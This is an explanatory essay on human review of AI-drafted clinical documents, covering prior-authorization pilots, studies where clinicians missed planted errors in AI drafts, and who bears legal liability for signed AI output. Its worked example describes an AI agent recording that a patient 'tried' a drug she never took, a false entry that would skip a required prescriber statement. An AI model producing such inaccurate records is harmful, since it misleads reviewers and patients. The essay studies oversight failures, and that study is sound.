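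Texas offers some evidence that the human reviewer matters. About 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first check. These figures cover a short period in one state, and clinics may have sent better documents in the meantime. But physicians who reverse more than half of the initial failures are evidently not just confirming them. EFF argues that human reviewers are a safeguard only if they have the time and authority to overrule the software, and research on rushed review suggests the same requirement.

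Fewer patients now get the treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first half of the year and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may have been treatment that doctors should never have offered, and some may have been lost because people like Curry gave up on the paperwork.

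TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to end the pilot in the summer of 2026 and that CMS plans to extend it to more services.

### Mrs Doyle's form, with two signatures

Suppose Mrs Doyle, who is 81, has a Medicare drug plan. The plan pays for the drug her doctor wants only after she has tried a cheaper one, a requirement known as step therapy. The AI agent has written that she tried the cheaper drug.

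| Entry | The draft | The chart | Who should sign for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, plan number | Correct | The same | Office staff |
| Diagnosis and drug codes | Correct | They match the doctor's order | Office staff |
| Cheaper drug | "Tried" | A note that the doctor discussed it with her, but no prescription | Office staff |
| Why she needs the requested drug | The cheaper drug is unsuitable | The doctor's reasons, if the doctor wrote them down | Prescriber |

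An office worker with no medical training can find the false entry by looking for a prescription for the cheaper drug, then for a record that a pharmacy supplied it, and then reading the note that the agent relied on. Medicare's model form has a space for the dates of each drug trial, which helps because a drug that Mrs Doyle never took has no dates. An empty record doesn't quite prove that she never took it, since another clinic may have given her samples, but the worker can ask her.

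The same worker can't judge whether Mrs Doyle needs the more expensive drug. They could confirm that the doctor wrote a reason in the chart, but not that the reason is good.

The word "tried" makes the request appear to meet the plan's rule, so it may go through as routine. Without that word, Mrs Doyle needs an exception, and Medicare requires a supporting statement from her prescriber. The agent's mistake would therefore have skipped that statement, which is the only part of the process that requires a doctor.

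The patient may still get the drug if the request is truthful. Her doctor can state that the cheaper drug would work less well for her or would harm her, without making her try it first. If the doctor has no reason to think so, she should probably try the cheaper drug.

A clinic could put two statements on its own version of the form:

- **Submitter:** I checked the patient's details, the codes and the treatment history against the records listed here. I am not giving an opinion on whether she needs the treatment.
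- **Prescriber:** I have read this request. The reasons given for the treatment are mine, and I considered the alternatives for this patient.

The worker who submits the form should sign before the doctor, because the doctor's reasons depend on the treatment history. If the worker changes "tried" to "discussed" after the doctor has signed, the doctor has to look again. The doctor should also see the whole form, not only the paragraph of reasons. Mrs Doyle's doctor remembers the conversation about the cheaper drug and might catch the mistake if the worker missed it.

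Many insurers' forms have room for only one signature. The clinic can still keep both statements on file and let the prescriber sign the insurer's form. Medicare uses a similar arrangement for some certifications of care. According to the eCFR, the provider obtains the separately signed statements, keeps them, and certifies on the bill that it has them.

At two minutes each, the second signatures on 40 requests a week would take a physician 80 minutes. Many of these requests will be repeat approvals for patients whose treatment hasn't changed. A clinic could reasonably save time by letting staff renew those on the prescriber's earlier statement, as long as the insurer allows it and the prescriber has confirmed within a set period that the reasons still hold.

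## Whether reviewers catch the mistakes in AI drafts

The three views differ on who should sign and when, but all of them rely on the signer to notice when a draft is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians AI output containing mistakes and counting how many they miss. Clinicians did worst in the experiment most like signing a draft.

### Doctors who sent the wrong message

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation of AI message drafting, which more than 100 American health systems already use. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained a significant mistake:

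- A typing error in the name of a medicine.
- Outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination.
- A reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each mistake, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

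The patients were fictitious, so the doctors had no memory of them, and neither account mentions a time limit. But this was ordinary primary care, and the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Most of the doctors missed the mistake in that case even though they had the right training to catch it.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. So a hospital can't learn much about whether its reviewers catch mistakes by asking them how confident they feel.

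### Training doctors to doubt the AI

Doctors might catch more AI mistakes if they were taught how language models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

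The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-set group. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained bad advice. If the physicians who received that set did as well as the other group on the three cases with good advice, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

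Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The cases were invented, so again no physician knew the patient. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, far longer than most clinicians could spend on a draft in a queue, but time and training together didn't protect them from the adviser's mistakes. However, they were working out a diagnosis with the adviser rather than approving a finished document, and the adviser was wrong half the time, much more often than any tool a hospital would knowingly install.

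### Pharmacists with an AI assistant

In most of the pharmacy research, the AI checks a prescription that a human wrote, and the pharmacist decides whether to believe the AI. This is a different job from approving an AI agent's draft, but the research still shows how pharmacists respond to good and bad advice about medicines.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore fictional cases of patients with complicated illnesses and a median of 13 medication orders. The pharmacists had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases. They identified 46% of the prescribing errors without the AI and 61% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

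However, the pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the AI (43%) than alone (52%). Poor advice from the AI may have misled some of them. The study was small, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. But the result still matters, because a hospital would want a pharmacist to catch a wrong dose in Mrs Doyle's order.

The gain was larger in a study from Shanghai, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Two pharmacists with one or two years' experience reviewed 213 real prescriptions, 62 of which were inappropriate. They caught 34 of the 62 working alone and 61 with AI alerts, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 with the alerts.

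The researchers had removed the patients' identities, and neither the AI nor the pharmacists could see kidney tests or earlier medicines. More importantly, the AI had flagged all 62 bad prescriptions, so the pharmacists never faced a mistake that it had missed, which is the kind a signer is there to catch. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may not check orders closely when there is no alert.

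In the study, the AI wrongly flagged 15 good prescriptions. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of these alerts and accepted five. They also dismissed one correct alert.

A US trial included mistakes in both directions. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of pills in a bottle with a picture of the correct drug. Each made 200 checks, half of them with AI help, in a session that typically lasted an hour, which allows at most about 18 seconds per check. Some saw only the AI's verdict on features such as colour and shape, while others also saw how certain it was.

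| Pills in the bottle | AI's advice | Correct decisions with no AI | With the AI's verdict only | With its uncertainty as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Reject (right) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug | Accept (right) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice improved reviewers' decisions, though bad advice usually made them worse. The pharmacists were far better than the primary care doctors at resisting bad advice, probably because two pictures side by side showed them everything they needed. Mrs Doyle's doctor has no comparable picture to check the dose against.

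The second row of the table deserves caution because each pharmacist saw only two bottles in which the AI approved the wrong drug. Each percentage with AI help in that row is therefore based on 30 decisions, and the apparent benefit of showing uncertainty is 25 correct decisions instead of 23.

### Why careful people miss mistakes

Automation bias gets worse when people are busy. AHRQ points out that hospitals buy AI tools to save clinicians effort, but clinicians can only save that effort by checking less. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, also mentions tiredness at the end of long shifts, financial pressure to work quickly, and diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else is checking. If a hospital adds a second signature to make up for a weak first one, each signer may rely on the other to check.

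Rare mistakes are also harder to find than common ones, because people stop looking for something they hardly ever see. People's attention fades during any long, repetitive task, and it fades more when the system is nearly always right. A better AI agent will therefore make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

This makes the experiments hard to apply to a hospital. Biro's team put mistakes in 22% of the drafts, and the Pakistani researchers put them in half of the recommendations given to one group. Lester's AI was wrong 21% of the time because the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy from 98%. If an agent is wrong once in a hundred drafts, its reviewers may well be less alert than these volunteers were. But a doctor who knows that a real patient will take the drug may try harder than one paid to take part in a simulation.

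Reviewers miss some mistakes because they lack the information to see them, and the AI may lack it too. In the system that *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined, the AI could read a patient's medicines list but not the notes from earlier visits. Of its 139 replies to general medical questions, 52 fell short in gathering information, for instance by failing to ask the right follow-up question. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations in which drafts often missed the clinical context. A doctor who reads only the draft lacks the same context, which they could find by opening the chart.

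Omissions are also common, and nothing in the draft shows that something is missing. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which AI-written clinical notes had an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented information. Omissions outnumbered inventions in the discharge studies too.

The four mistakes in Biro's experiment differed in what it took to catch them. Anyone who reads slowly can spot a misspelt drug name, but spotting outdated vaccine advice requires knowing the current guidance. To catch the mistakes involving the clot and the ketoacidosis, the doctor had to think about the patient's symptoms as if no draft existed, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

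### A thousand drafts

Suppose an AI agent produces 1,000 drafts and 5% of them, or 50, contain a mistake. A reviewer who reads every draft before release and catches 60% of mistakes stops 30 and lets 20 through. If the same reviewer instead reads a random 10% of drafts after release, all 50 mistakes will already have taken effect, and the reviewer will find about three of the five or so in the sample.

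The general rule is:

mistakes found = drafts × error rate × share read × catch rate

The table applies it to reviewers of different quality. The weakest is close to the average doctor in Biro's experiment.

| Catch rate | Found of 50 if the reviewer reads 10% | If the reviewer reads 50% | If the reviewer reads all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 60% | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

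A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes in the drafts they read can find more mistakes by reading half the drafts than a reviewer who catches 30% can find by reading all of them. The first reviewer would need to read only a third of the drafts to find as many as the second.

In a hospital that reviews a 10% sample of drafts, the choice of reviewer hardly matters. Replacing the weakest reviewer in the table with the strongest finds three more mistakes, while having the weakest reviewer read every draft finds 13 or 14 more. If every draft is already being read, replacing the weakest reviewer with the strongest finds 30 more. The choice of who signs therefore matters most in hospitals that already require a signature on every draft.

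Reviewers who read more drafts usually read each one faster. A reviewer with 500 minutes could spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 drafts or two minutes on each of 250. If the quick reading catches 20% of the mistakes in the drafts it covers and the slow reading catches 80%, both plans find about the same number of mistakes when the 250 drafts are chosen at random. The slow plan is better only if the hospital can pick out the drafts that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm, and it leaves the other 750 unread.

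Reviewers also hold up good drafts. Without AI help, the pharmacists in the pill experiment wrongly rejected about 5% of the correctly filled bottles. At that rate, a reviewer would hold up about 50 of 950 good drafts, as many as there were bad drafts in total. Most of these delays would be harmless, but some patients need the drug that evening.

### Whether the decision owner catches more

These experiments don't show who the 90% reviewer is, because none of them gave the same AI drafts both to clinicians who had made the underlying decision and to clinicians who hadn't, or both to prescribers and to pharmacists. The first two views therefore rest on reasoning about what each signer knows, not on a direct test of which signer finds more mistakes.

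In the experiments, primary care doctors reviewed primary care messages and pharmacists reviewed prescriptions, and both groups missed many mistakes. Having a reviewer from the right specialty is clearly not enough. It may still be much better than having one from the wrong specialty, but the experiments didn't test that, for example by having a dermatologist check the ketoacidosis reply.

The experiments did not test whether reviewers catch more mistakes when the patient is their own, because none of the reviewers knew the patients. Stanford's discharge pilot used treating doctors, but it had no comparison group of reviewers who didn't know the patients.

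An owner can compare the draft with a plan they already have, as Mrs Doyle's doctor could, but may be worse at finding a mistake they already believe. AHRQ describes confirmation bias as the habit of checking output less closely when it agrees with what one already suspects. If the doctor had mistakenly thought that Mrs Doyle weighed 58 kg, the agent's draft would have seemed to confirm it, and a pharmacist with no prior view of the case might have been more likely to catch the mistake.

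The advantage of ownership may also shrink as clinicians rely more on AI. People tend to remember information they produced themselves better than information they only read, so AHRQ suggests that doctors who leave their notes to an AI scribe may recall less about their patients. A doctor who has approved a week of AI-written notes about Mrs Doyle is formally her decision owner, but may remember less to check the next draft against than a doctor who wrote the notes.

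A hospital could test all of this fairly cheaply. It could take drafts for patients who have just gone home, plant mistakes and omissions in them, and give each draft to the treating doctor, a covering colleague and a pharmacist, all with the same chart and the same few minutes to review it. Using a training copy of the record would keep the faulty orders from reaching patients.

### The case against relying on a "clinician in the loop"

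Some critics think no choice of reviewer will solve the problem of missed errors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend having a "clinician in the loop", who reviews and approves AI output before anyone acts on it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't reliably detect the errors of complex systems.

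The article opens with an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which the AI tool flags as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's reading, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to write extra documentation, reassure the patient, and answer for the delay if the tool was right. A sign-off screen creates the same imbalance when approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason.

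Price (2024), a law professor at the University of Michigan, observes in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that people tend to imagine the human in the loop as a well-trained physician with plenty of time, but the actual reviewer may have neither the training nor the time. Under FDA guidance issued in 2022, software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a medical device only if it is not for urgent decisions, offers more than one recommendation, and gives the clinician enough information to evaluate them. Price notes that a tired clinician can still simply pick the option at the top of the list.

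Price also asks what the human reviewer is there to do. A hospital may want a reviewer to make the whole system more accurate, while a patient wants someone to put her interests first, and a doctor may want to stay in charge. A reviewer who clears 200 drafts in an afternoon might satisfy the hospital but not the patient. Price proposes designing some AI systems so that they don't depend on an expert reviewer, because AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce.

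Some evidence suggests that human reviewers add less than people assume. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials, including one from 2026, in which doctors working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone. Supporters of Utah's approach could fairly cite these trials. But the trials used written cases that gave the model all the relevant information, whereas in a hospital the reviewer's main advantage is knowing what the chart leaves out or gets wrong.

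Other studies found that reviewers help. In Shanghai, the pharmacists raised accuracy from 93.0% for the AI alone to 97.2% by filtering its false alarms. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors are probably easier to catch, because a misheard word often makes an odd sentence. Toro-Tobon is right that review cannot be a failsafe, but a reviewer who stops even a third of the mistakes is worth having, provided the hospital doesn't treat the signature as proof that the draft was safe.

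### Better displays and the danger of good sources

Better tools might help reviewers catch more mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three pieces of the advice were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic-light signal for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

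The traffic light came from the average rating of three other AI models. That should catch faulty reasoning, but if all four models read Mrs Doyle's weight as 58 kg, the light will be green.

Another common suggestion is to show the evidence behind each draft. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who answered written questions without seeing patients. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

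In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and they reflect what physicians believed about the sources rather than what the researchers assigned. But they suggest that a plausible citation can lead a doctor to abandon the right answer. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the harm.

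For a medication change, showing the patient's own data would probably be safer than linking to a guideline. A citation to the apixaban label would be correct, but it would make Mrs Doyle's wrong dose look better supported. Showing the dated entry "weight 58 kg" beside "weight 66 kg, this morning" would give the reviewer a reason to stop.

Software could also let the reviewer change a fact and see how the recommendation responds. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for emergency patients that records the probability it gave to every option at each step. A work-up takes about two seconds, so a reviewer can remove or replace one result and run it again. In four cases where the agent was confident but wrong, the researchers traced each decision to a single imaging report. With a tool like this, Mrs Doyle's doctor could enter 66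 kg and see the recommendation change back to 5 mg, but would first have to suspect that the recorded weight was wrong.

### Measuring the review

Reviewers also need time, and hospitals tend to underestimate how much. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that speed, 40 drafts would take three hours. Doctors won't do this work if their hospital expects them to fit it between patients. Protected time makes careful review possible, but the trial in Pakistan suggests it doesn't guarantee it.

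Software can record how long a draft was open, as the Shanghai system did for each prescription. Very short times are informative because nobody can review a case in 1.2 seconds, Cigna's disputed average per denial. Long times are harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have been on the telephone. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* used an eye tracker to see where pharmacists look, but few hospitals would put one on every desk.

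Hospitals can also measure how often reviewers override the AI and how much they edit its drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists "edit distance", a measure of how much the final text differs from the draft, among the usual metrics. Neither measure shows whether the reviewer was right. The Shanghai pharmacists overrode 14% of the alerts, and the researchers had to check those decisions against an expert panel to learn that 10 of the 11 overrides were correct.

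Asking reviewers to rate the drafts is even less reliable. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for safety problems. If they tended to skip the rating on their busiest days, the sample would leave out the notes they had read least carefully. Physicians also can't report a mistake in a survey if they missed it when signing.

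A hospital could measure this most directly as the experimenters did, by planting known mistakes in drafts and counting how many each reviewer catches. It could add a few to the queue each month, including some omissions. The software would have to withdraw a planted draft as soon as someone approved it, and staff should know about the practice in advance. The hospital could then use its own catch rate in the calculation. If different kinds of signer reviewed the same planted drafts, the results would also begin to show which kind catches more mistakes.

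## Who answers for harm when the signer did not make the decision

Reviewers miss many mistakes in AI drafts, and some of these will harm patients. The person who signed may then have to answer for a decision that an AI system made. Pharmacists, covering doctors and supervisors have long been in a similar position, because part of their job is to approve other people's decisions. Courts have been deciding for decades when to hold them responsible.

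A signer can be accountable in several ways, and the outcomes needn't match.

| Kind of accountability | Who enforces it | What they ask | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | Licensing board or professional regulator | Did the signer meet the profession's standards? | Reprimand, conditions, loss of licence |
| Negligence | The patient, in court | Did the signer take reasonable care, and did the lapse cause the harm? | Compensation |
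| Employer's liability | The patient, in court | Was the signer an employee doing their job, or did the employer itself act carelessly? | Compensation from the employer |
| Developer's liability | The patient or the hospital, in court | Was the software defective, or the company careless? | Compensation from the company |
| Duty to explain | The patient or a regulator | Has someone told the patient what happened and why? | An explanation, often an apology |

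Chemist and Druggist's *With access to records comes greater responsibility* describes a pharmacist who was disciplined after a prescriber's error. The prescriber meant to order 10 mg of slow-release morphine but wrote 100 mg. The pharmacy's records showed no earlier prescription above 10 mg, yet the pharmacist didn't query the new one, and the patient died. The pharmacist received a reprimand, which does not compensate the patient's family.

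Utah has deliberately separated professional discipline from liability for negligence. According to Holland & Knight, the state's three newest AI agreements suspend enforcement of certain professional-conduct rules for the companies and some of their clinicians, but don't change the standard of care or protect anyone from a lawsuit. A doctor in the acne pilot could therefore keep their licence and still lose a negligence case.

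### Pharmacists who filled the prescription as written

For controlled drugs, American law gives pharmacists a share of the responsibility for prescribing decisions they didn't make. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". The rule is aimed at prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose, so a pharmacist who knowingly supplies opioids for resale can't use a doctor's signature as a defence. It has little to do with honest dosing mistakes.

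English courts have applied a similar idea to ordinary medicines. In *Dwyer v Roderick* (1982), a GP prescribed an overdose of Migril, a migraine drug, and the pharmacist dispensed it as written. The patient was severely injured. The judge said pharmacists must use independent judgment to make sure a drug suits the patient and matches the prescription. The pharmacist's side bore 40% of the blame.

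A Pennsylvania court reached a similar conclusion in 1986 about another migraine drug. According to the article *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (2021), the court reasoned that all doctors sometimes make mistakes, so each member of the health care team must be, "to a limited extent, his brother's keeper". The pharmacy bore 65% of the liability, although it had filled the prescription correctly.

In the Court of Appeal case *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd* (1989), the pharmacist bore an even larger share of the blame, 75% to the doctor's 25%. The doctor's handwriting was so bad that the pharmacist read Amoxil, an antibiotic, as Daonil, a diabetes drug, and the patient suffered brain damage. But the strength and directions fitted Amoxil and made no sense for Daonil, so the pharmacist should have realised that something was wrong. Magrath (1988), in *Illegible prescriptions*, thought this was the first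 time a patient had successfully sued the doctor as well as the pharmacist over a misread prescription.

The pharmacist's large share in *Prendergast* is easy to understand because the pharmacist had made a separate mistake. *Dwyer* and *Riff* are closer to AI sign-off because the pharmacists in both cases passed on someone else's error without adding their own.

### A prescription for eight times the usual dose

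The High Court's judgment in *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006) describes in unusual detail what a careful checker should do. Cathy Horton had taken 0.5 mg of dexamethasone, a steroid, for years because her adrenal glands didn't work properly. In July 2001 her GP mistakenly prescribed 4 mg tablets.

The pharmacist noticed that the new tablets were eight times as strong. He looked in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British guide to medicines, which gave a usual range of 0.5 to 10 mg a day. Because 4 mg was within that range, he didn't ring the GP or ask Horton. British pharmacies had no 4 mg tablets, so he supplied 2 mg tablets and roughly doubled the number.

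The judge found the pharmacist negligent. Checking the guide might have been enough for a patient with no history at that pharmacy, but the screen showed seven earlier prescriptions, all for 0.5 mg tablets. The judge said the pharmacist should have questioned whether the doctor really intended such a large increase. The company instructed staff in its procedures manual to query any change of strength, and the expert witnesses on both sides agreed that he should have queried this one. Lloyds Pharmacy, his employer, was liable for his mistake.

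Courts in these cases look at what the person could have known and what a competent person in the same job would have questioned. The first test makes a long record risky for a reviewer. An AI agent's screen may give a pharmacist access to ten years of Mrs Doyle's notes, including both of her recorded weights. If the pharmacist signs after 20 seconds, a lawyer can later point out that the correct weight was two clicks away.

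The GP's prescription didn't state how many tablets to take, and the pharmacist never asked. The judge decided that asking would not have prevented the harm, because the GP or Horton would have answered "one a day" and the pharmacist would have supplied the same tablets. A careless signer may therefore escape liability if careful checking would have led to the same result.

Horton next saw a doctor in New York State, who worked out her dose from the pharmacy's label and what she told him. He prescribed 4 mg tablets, and these made her ill. She developed Cushing's syndrome, a disorder caused by too much steroid, with paranoia and panic attacks, and spent time in a psychiatric hospital.

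Lloyds blamed the second doctor, who told the court, "We are allowed to rely on another physician's prescription". The judge wasn't persuaded that the doctor had been negligent, partly because Lloyds had called no expert to say so. The judge held Lloyds responsible because its pharmacist should have foreseen that another doctor would read the label. The GP had settled privately, so the court never divided the blame.

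Suppose the mistaken cut to Mrs Doyle's apixaban goes through, and three months later another doctor renews the 2.5 mg dose shown on the bottle. That doctor could make the same defence as the New York doctor, and a court might trace responsibility back to whoever signed the original cut. But the New York doctor relied on what he took to be another physician's judgment. A doctor who knows that an AI agent chose the dose has less reason to assume that a person has already considered it.

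### How far American pharmacists must check

American states differ on how much a pharmacist must question a prescription. In a case described by Pharmacy Times (2008), a state supreme court ruled that a pharmacist owed the patient no legal duty. The court relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company warns the doctor about a drug's risks and the doctor decides what to tell the patient.

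In 2016, a New York appeals court dismissed a case against CVS, the pharmacy chain, over a patient's death from hydromorphone poisoning. Barclay Damon's *Pharmacists Now Have a Broader Duty to Take Additional Measures* (2016) reports that CVS argued that pharmacists need only supply the right drug with the right dose and directions. The court rejected such a limited duty. But according to New York Appellate Digest, a pharmacist there need not inquire further unless there is a "clear-cut contraindication", a plain reason why the patient shouldn't have the drug.

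In a case described in Berman & Simmons' *Tort Law*, Indiana's Supreme Court decided that a pharmacy had a duty to step in when a customer was refilling his prescriptions so quickly that he was probably taking dangerous amounts. It also decided that the pharmacy had its own relationship with him, separate from the doctor's.

The New York rule would probably have excused a pharmacist who dispensed Mrs Doyle's 2.5 mg tablets, since half the usual dose is not a clear-cut contraindication. But the rule protects pharmacists who have not taken on independent judgment of the prescription. A hospital pharmacist who approves an AI agent's dose change under a collaborative practice agreement takes on that judgment. The rulings that favour pharmacists also assume that a doctor has already decided what the patient should take.

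A pharmacist can remain responsible after querying a prescription. Meridian Lawyers describe an Australian pharmacist who saw that a GP had prescribed daily methotrexate for a skin condition. She rang the GP and told him that patients usually take it once a week. The patient later died, and the inquest drew attention to the pharmacist's duty to exercise independent judgment.

A pharmacist also needs to be able to prove the call took place. In a case reported by Pharmacy Times (2002), a jury awarded $2.5 million against a pharmacy chain after the other defendants had settled for $10,000. The chain wanted the doctor and his clinic to pay more, but the court refused because testimony suggested that the pharmacist had never rung the clinic.

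### Doctors who never saw the patient

American courts have also held that doctors can owe a duty to patients they have never met. In *Lownsbury v. VanBuren* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a doctor who had agreed to supervise residents at a teaching hospital could owe a duty to a patient under their care even if he had no contact with her.

In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a Minnesota nurse practitioner thought a patient needed to be admitted to hospital and phoned the doctor who handled admissions. He advised against it, and she died of an infection three days later. The Minnesota Supreme Court let her family's claim go ahead. It decided that the family didn't need to show a doctor-patient relationship, because the doctor could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his answer.

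Neither ruling made the doctor automatically liable for someone else's mistake. The families still had to show that he had fallen below the standard expected of a doctor in that position. But a doctor in another city who approves AI drafts can't count on defeating a claim by saying they never saw the patient.

Supervisors often co-sign notes after the patient has gone home. A late signature can't have caused an injury that had already happened, but the supervisor may be liable if a careful reading would have let someone correct the treatment in time. The same presumably applies to a doctor who checks a sample of an AI system's renewals after the pharmacy has supplied them.

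### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Critics think applying these rules to AI would be unfair to clinicians. In 2024 Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and colleagues warned that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks". A clinician who accepts or rejects an AI recommendation may absorb the legal blame for a system they didn't design and can't inspect. The law treats the decision as theirs even though their role may be little more than a quick sense check.

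Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had made a more general version of the argument in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples was the Air France crash of 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

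The research on reviewers supports part of this argument. When most primary care doctors miss a planted mistake in ordinary conditions, it is hard to call each of them unusually careless. Negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent one, so if competent doctors usually miss the mistake, an injured patient may have no successful claim against the signer, or perhaps against anyone else.

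One argument for holding hospitals and developers liable is that they can prevent the harm. Hospitals decide how many drafts a doctor gets and how much time the doctor has to read them. Developers decide whether the agent uses a patient's latest weight or an old one. If it uses an old one, a doctor can catch the error for one patient, but the developer can fix it for every patient affected. Hospitals and developers can also insure against large claims more easily than an individual nurse can.

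A policy the American Medical Association adopted in 2019 says that developers of autonomous AI systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and must accept it. If an employer requires clinicians to use a system and leaves them no way to reduce its risks, the association wants the employer to carry the liability. The principle is reasonable, though the association represents doctors, who would benefit from it.

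Suing a developer is harder than suing a doctor. An injured patient can often win a claim over a defective product without proving carelessness, but generally has to prove it in a claim over a poor service. The Supreme Court of California has ruled that a pharmacist supplying a prescription drug provides a service rather than a product. American courts have not yet settled whether medical AI is a product or a service. In the European Union, a new product liability directive counts software as a product and will cover products sold after 9 December 2026.

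A developer could also try to shift liability to the signer by arguing that the doctor who approved the draft was a learned intermediary, like a doctor who prescribes a drug after reading the manufacturer's warnings. If courts accept that argument, the clinician's signature would help protect the company, which would have less reason to fix the software.

Defenders of individual liability reply that people sign more carelessly when they face no consequences, and that busy staff will soon treat the signature as a formality if the law does. They add that the signer may be the only person who can correct a mistake in time. A developer, for example, cannot ask the ward nurse what a patient weighed that morning.

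This is a good reason to keep the signer accountable, but it doesn't follow that the signer should pay the damages. When a patient successfully sues over care in an English NHS hospital, the hospital's indemnity scheme normally pays, and the General Medical Council can still investigate the doctor. A hospital could pay for all harm from AI drafts and still discipline a doctor who approved 50 of them in ten seconds. For that discipline to be fair, the hospital would also have to give its doctors enough time to read the drafts.

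### Doctronic's terms of service

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot shows how a company can try to avoid liability by contract. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, which left it unclear who was accountable for errors.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quoted the company's claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The company's terms also denied any doctor-patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would never come close to $200, so a patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal could have claimed at most $200 under those terms.

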